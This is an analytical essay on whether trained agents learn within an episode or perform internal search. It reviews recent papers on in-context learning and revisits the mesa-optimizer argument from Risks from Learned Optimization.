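Shah treated the best policy as a first approximation to what training will produce, to be corrected where training runs into difficulty. This approximation works well for hidden tasks like the dark room, where every policy close to the maximum uses the history. It is less informative for visible tasks, where learning earns no extra reward but is still possible, so policies with and without memory can tie for best. Which of the tied policies training finds depends on the network's design, its data, and any tendency of training to favour simple solutions.

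Learning might arise early in training, before the agent can read the lamp reliably. Suppose it reads the lamp correctly in 75% of episodes and otherwise makes the same mistake on all ten pulls. Switching after a failed pull would then earn it an extra 2.25 payouts per episode on average, just as with an unreliable lamp. Once the agent reads the lamp perfectly, this habit no longer affects its payouts, so the agent might keep it. Researchers could turn the lamp off after training and check whether the agent still averages more than 5 payouts per episode.

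This is speculative for agents that act, but experiments on prediction have found something similar.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a limited number of tasks drawn from a much larger range. In one of three settings, each task was an urn with its own mix of balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from the previous ones. The researchers compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes the balls come from one of the training urns and infers which one, while the generalizing predictor considers every possible mix.

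Suppose the two training urns were 80% red and 20% red, and a new urn contains only red balls. After ten reds, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, and its estimate of the chance of another red will never exceed 80%. If the generalizing predictor starts by treating all mixes as equally likely, its estimate is now 11/12, or about 92%, and will keep rising. Both predictors update as they see more balls, so both learn within the episode. However, the memorizing predictor can only identify which training task fits best, while the generalizing one can also handle tasks that were not in training.

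The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing predictor when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalized at first and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training tasks, but the solution becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A model of this trade-off with three adjustable numbers predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. The memorizing predictor was always the best one for the training tasks, so knowing the optimum wasn't enough to predict what the networks would do.

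Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, studied world models, which are networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. They distinguish recognizing a familiar environment from learning a new one, and derive upper bounds on the error of each method in an environment that wasn't used in training. In simplified form, after $T$ steps of experience,

$$\text{recognizing:}\;\; \min\!\left(\frac{k\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{T}},\; D\right) + m \qquad\qquad \text{learning:}\;\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{T}}$$

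Here $n$ is the number of training environments, $D$ is the largest difference between any two of them, and $m$ is the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar one from training. $K$ grows with the complexity of the environment, and $k$ is a constant. More experience shrinks the bound for learning towards zero, but it can't remove $m$ from the bound for recognizing. (Comparing upper bounds suggests which method training will favour but doesn't prove it.)

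Their experiments fit this account. In one set, networks predicted the motion of a pole on a cart. A network with a memory didn't learn to adapt when it was trained with a single setting of gravity, masses and pole length, as one would expect when nothing hidden varies between episodes. A network trained on four settings adapted to those four but did much worse on others. A version of it saved partway through training did better on unfamiliar settings than the final one.

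In another set, the networks predicted the next picture in a maze. The table shows the quality of their predictions in decibels (higher is better) after 10,000 steps in the same maze. Both networks had trained on the same number of pictures.

| Mazes used in training | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 24.7 |

Wang and colleagues also shuffled some of the earlier observations, which more strongly reduced the performance of the network trained on 32,000 mazes. That network apparently relied more on what it had seen in the current maze and less on what was stored in its weights.

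How much the tasks differ matters as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples. Each rule corresponds to a direction in space, and the training rules lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. Networks trained with an angle of up to about 120 degrees did well only on rules from the training range, while those trained with a larger angle did well on every rule, even in the opposite direction. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. When the training set had too few rules for its range, the networks fitted those rules but failed on new ones, even within that range.

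The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training range would have failed on rules well outside that range, because it assigns them zero probability. Goddard and colleagues point out that the networks could do better on those rules only because they hadn't matched the ideal predictor. Training can therefore produce a more general learner than the training tasks require.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also finds that training on more diverse tasks narrows the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. For one of the two kinds of learner it compares, this diversity also lowers accuracy on the familiar tasks.

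All of these results concern prediction, so they don't show whether an agent would learn to give up reward to gain information. The tasks were also hidden in nearly all of these experiments, so they are better evidence about which kind of learning emerges than about whether a visible task prevents learning. The main exception is the cart-pole network with a single setting.

### A learning algorithm from visible tasks

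*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a mathematical paper on training by reinforcement, provides a more surprising exception. It studies simplified transformers that estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. A standard method is temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves each state's estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With suitable weights, each layer of the transformer performs one round of these updates.

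The paper proves that these weights minimize a training loss as the number of layers goes to infinity. The loss measures the size of the average training update, so training that reached these weights would stay there, but the proof doesn't show that training must reach them. In small experiments with 30 layers, training did reach them approximately. A different training method, which uses complete returns, gave the same result, so the algorithm inside the network wasn't just a copy of the one that trained it.

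During this training, the network's input listed the reward of every state and the probability of every transition. Although the task was fully visible, the network came to carry out the steps of a learning algorithm. Within an episode, it was working out what its input implied, like the agent adding up four digits. It wasn't learning, because it had no evidence left to gather. But when the researchers then gave it only a sample of experience from a new task, its estimates improved as the sample grew. So a network trained only on visible tasks could learn about a hidden one.

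This is the clearest evidence here that training may produce a learning algorithm in an agent's weights even when the agent can see its task. But the networks were very small, and their structure suits temporal-difference learning unusually well, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary agents.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, extend the theory to a one-layer network that writes down intermediate results. The network's input here is a sample of experience, and each new result is one more round of temporal-difference learning. The bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor that depends on how much experience the input contains. The proof that the suitable weights again minimize the training loss assumes that all the training samples come from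 a single task, although the experiments used 5,000. Both papers cover only estimating the value of a fixed policy, not an agent that chooses its own actions.

### Learning is not search

The worry about mesa-optimizers is primarily about internal search rather than learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it works inside, not how well it behaves, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

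Learning within the episode and internal search can each occur without the other:

| | No internal search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| **No learning within the episode** | Pull the lit lever | Plan a route on a map that is always visible |
| **Learning within the episode** | Keep a running count for two noisy levers | Explore an unmapped maze, then plan routes through it |

An agent that keeps a running count learns, but it doesn't compare plans. The Sokoban networks can see the whole board, and they form and revise plans, which is at least close to search. So Shah was right that successful behaviour in a lever task is very weak evidence of search. Stronger evidence has to come from inside the network. For example, when researchers altered the Sokoban agents' internal plans, the agents' moves changed to match.

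Conjecture acknowledges that learning and planning are different, but expects that large agents that learn will also plan. Its preferred argument is that such an agent's policy approximates the average of the best actions for all the tasks still possible. The agent might therefore imagine a few likely tasks, work out the best action in each, and choose the action that does best overall. The post concedes that the agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average without planning.

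The average also doesn't describe the best policy, at least if "best action" means the best action for an agent that knows its task. An agent that chooses actions according to this average is doing Thompson sampling, and it never presses the switch in the room with ten levers.

Making the task visible may do little to discourage search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* offers a rough model of why diverse tasks favour it. Suppose there are $N$ tasks that each need a different policy, and training can do a total of $P$ units of optimization. Some of it, $f(x)$, can go into building a network that does $x$ units of its own optimization on whatever task it meets. Training has to divide the rest among all the tasks, so each task gets

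$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x$. With 5 tasks, a network that does no search gets 200 units per task, while one that searches as much as possible gets 100. With 100 tasks, the network without search gets only 10, while the one that searches still gets 100. The formula doesn't depend on whether the task is visible. An agent that sees a new map in every episode doesn't need to learn the map, but it still has to find a route.

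Training could favour search even with a single visible task. The paper notes that a general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than a list of all the turns in one long maze. If training is biased towards short descriptions, it might produce the general method from that one maze. A bias towards fast computation would make this less likely. Memory should also make search easier, according to the paper, because the network can save intermediate results. These are theoretical arguments, and the formula assumes that search is equally hard to build however many tasks there are.

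### What designers could gain by showing the task

The same paper suggests limiting AI systems to narrow ranges of tasks to make mesa-optimization less likely. Showing an agent its task is a different measure that mainly affects learning. If the task label covers everything that matters and the agent can interpret it, training no longer rewards the agent for experimenting to find out which task it has, and should discourage any experiment that reduces reward. The agent's behaviour should also be easier to check, because it need not depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

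A designer who wants to be more certain that the agent won't learn could also remove its memory and prevent it from storing information in its surroundings. This doesn't lower the best possible return if the label is complete and the network can do enough computation at each step. If the agent keeps its memory, it might still learn, and testing it only with the label present may not reveal this. Designers would also need to test it with missing, wrong and unfamiliar labels.

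For many useful agents, a complete label isn't possible. Nobody can tell a household robot in advance everything it will find in a house, and an assistant's user may not know exactly what they want. Preventing these agents from learning would make them worse at their jobs, and Shah doubted that a generally intelligent agent could do without such learning. Language models add a further difficulty because they usually learn to use evidence in their prompts long before a designer gives them a particular job. Stating the task clearly in the prompt may leave them less to find out, but it doesn't remove their ability to learn from the prompt.
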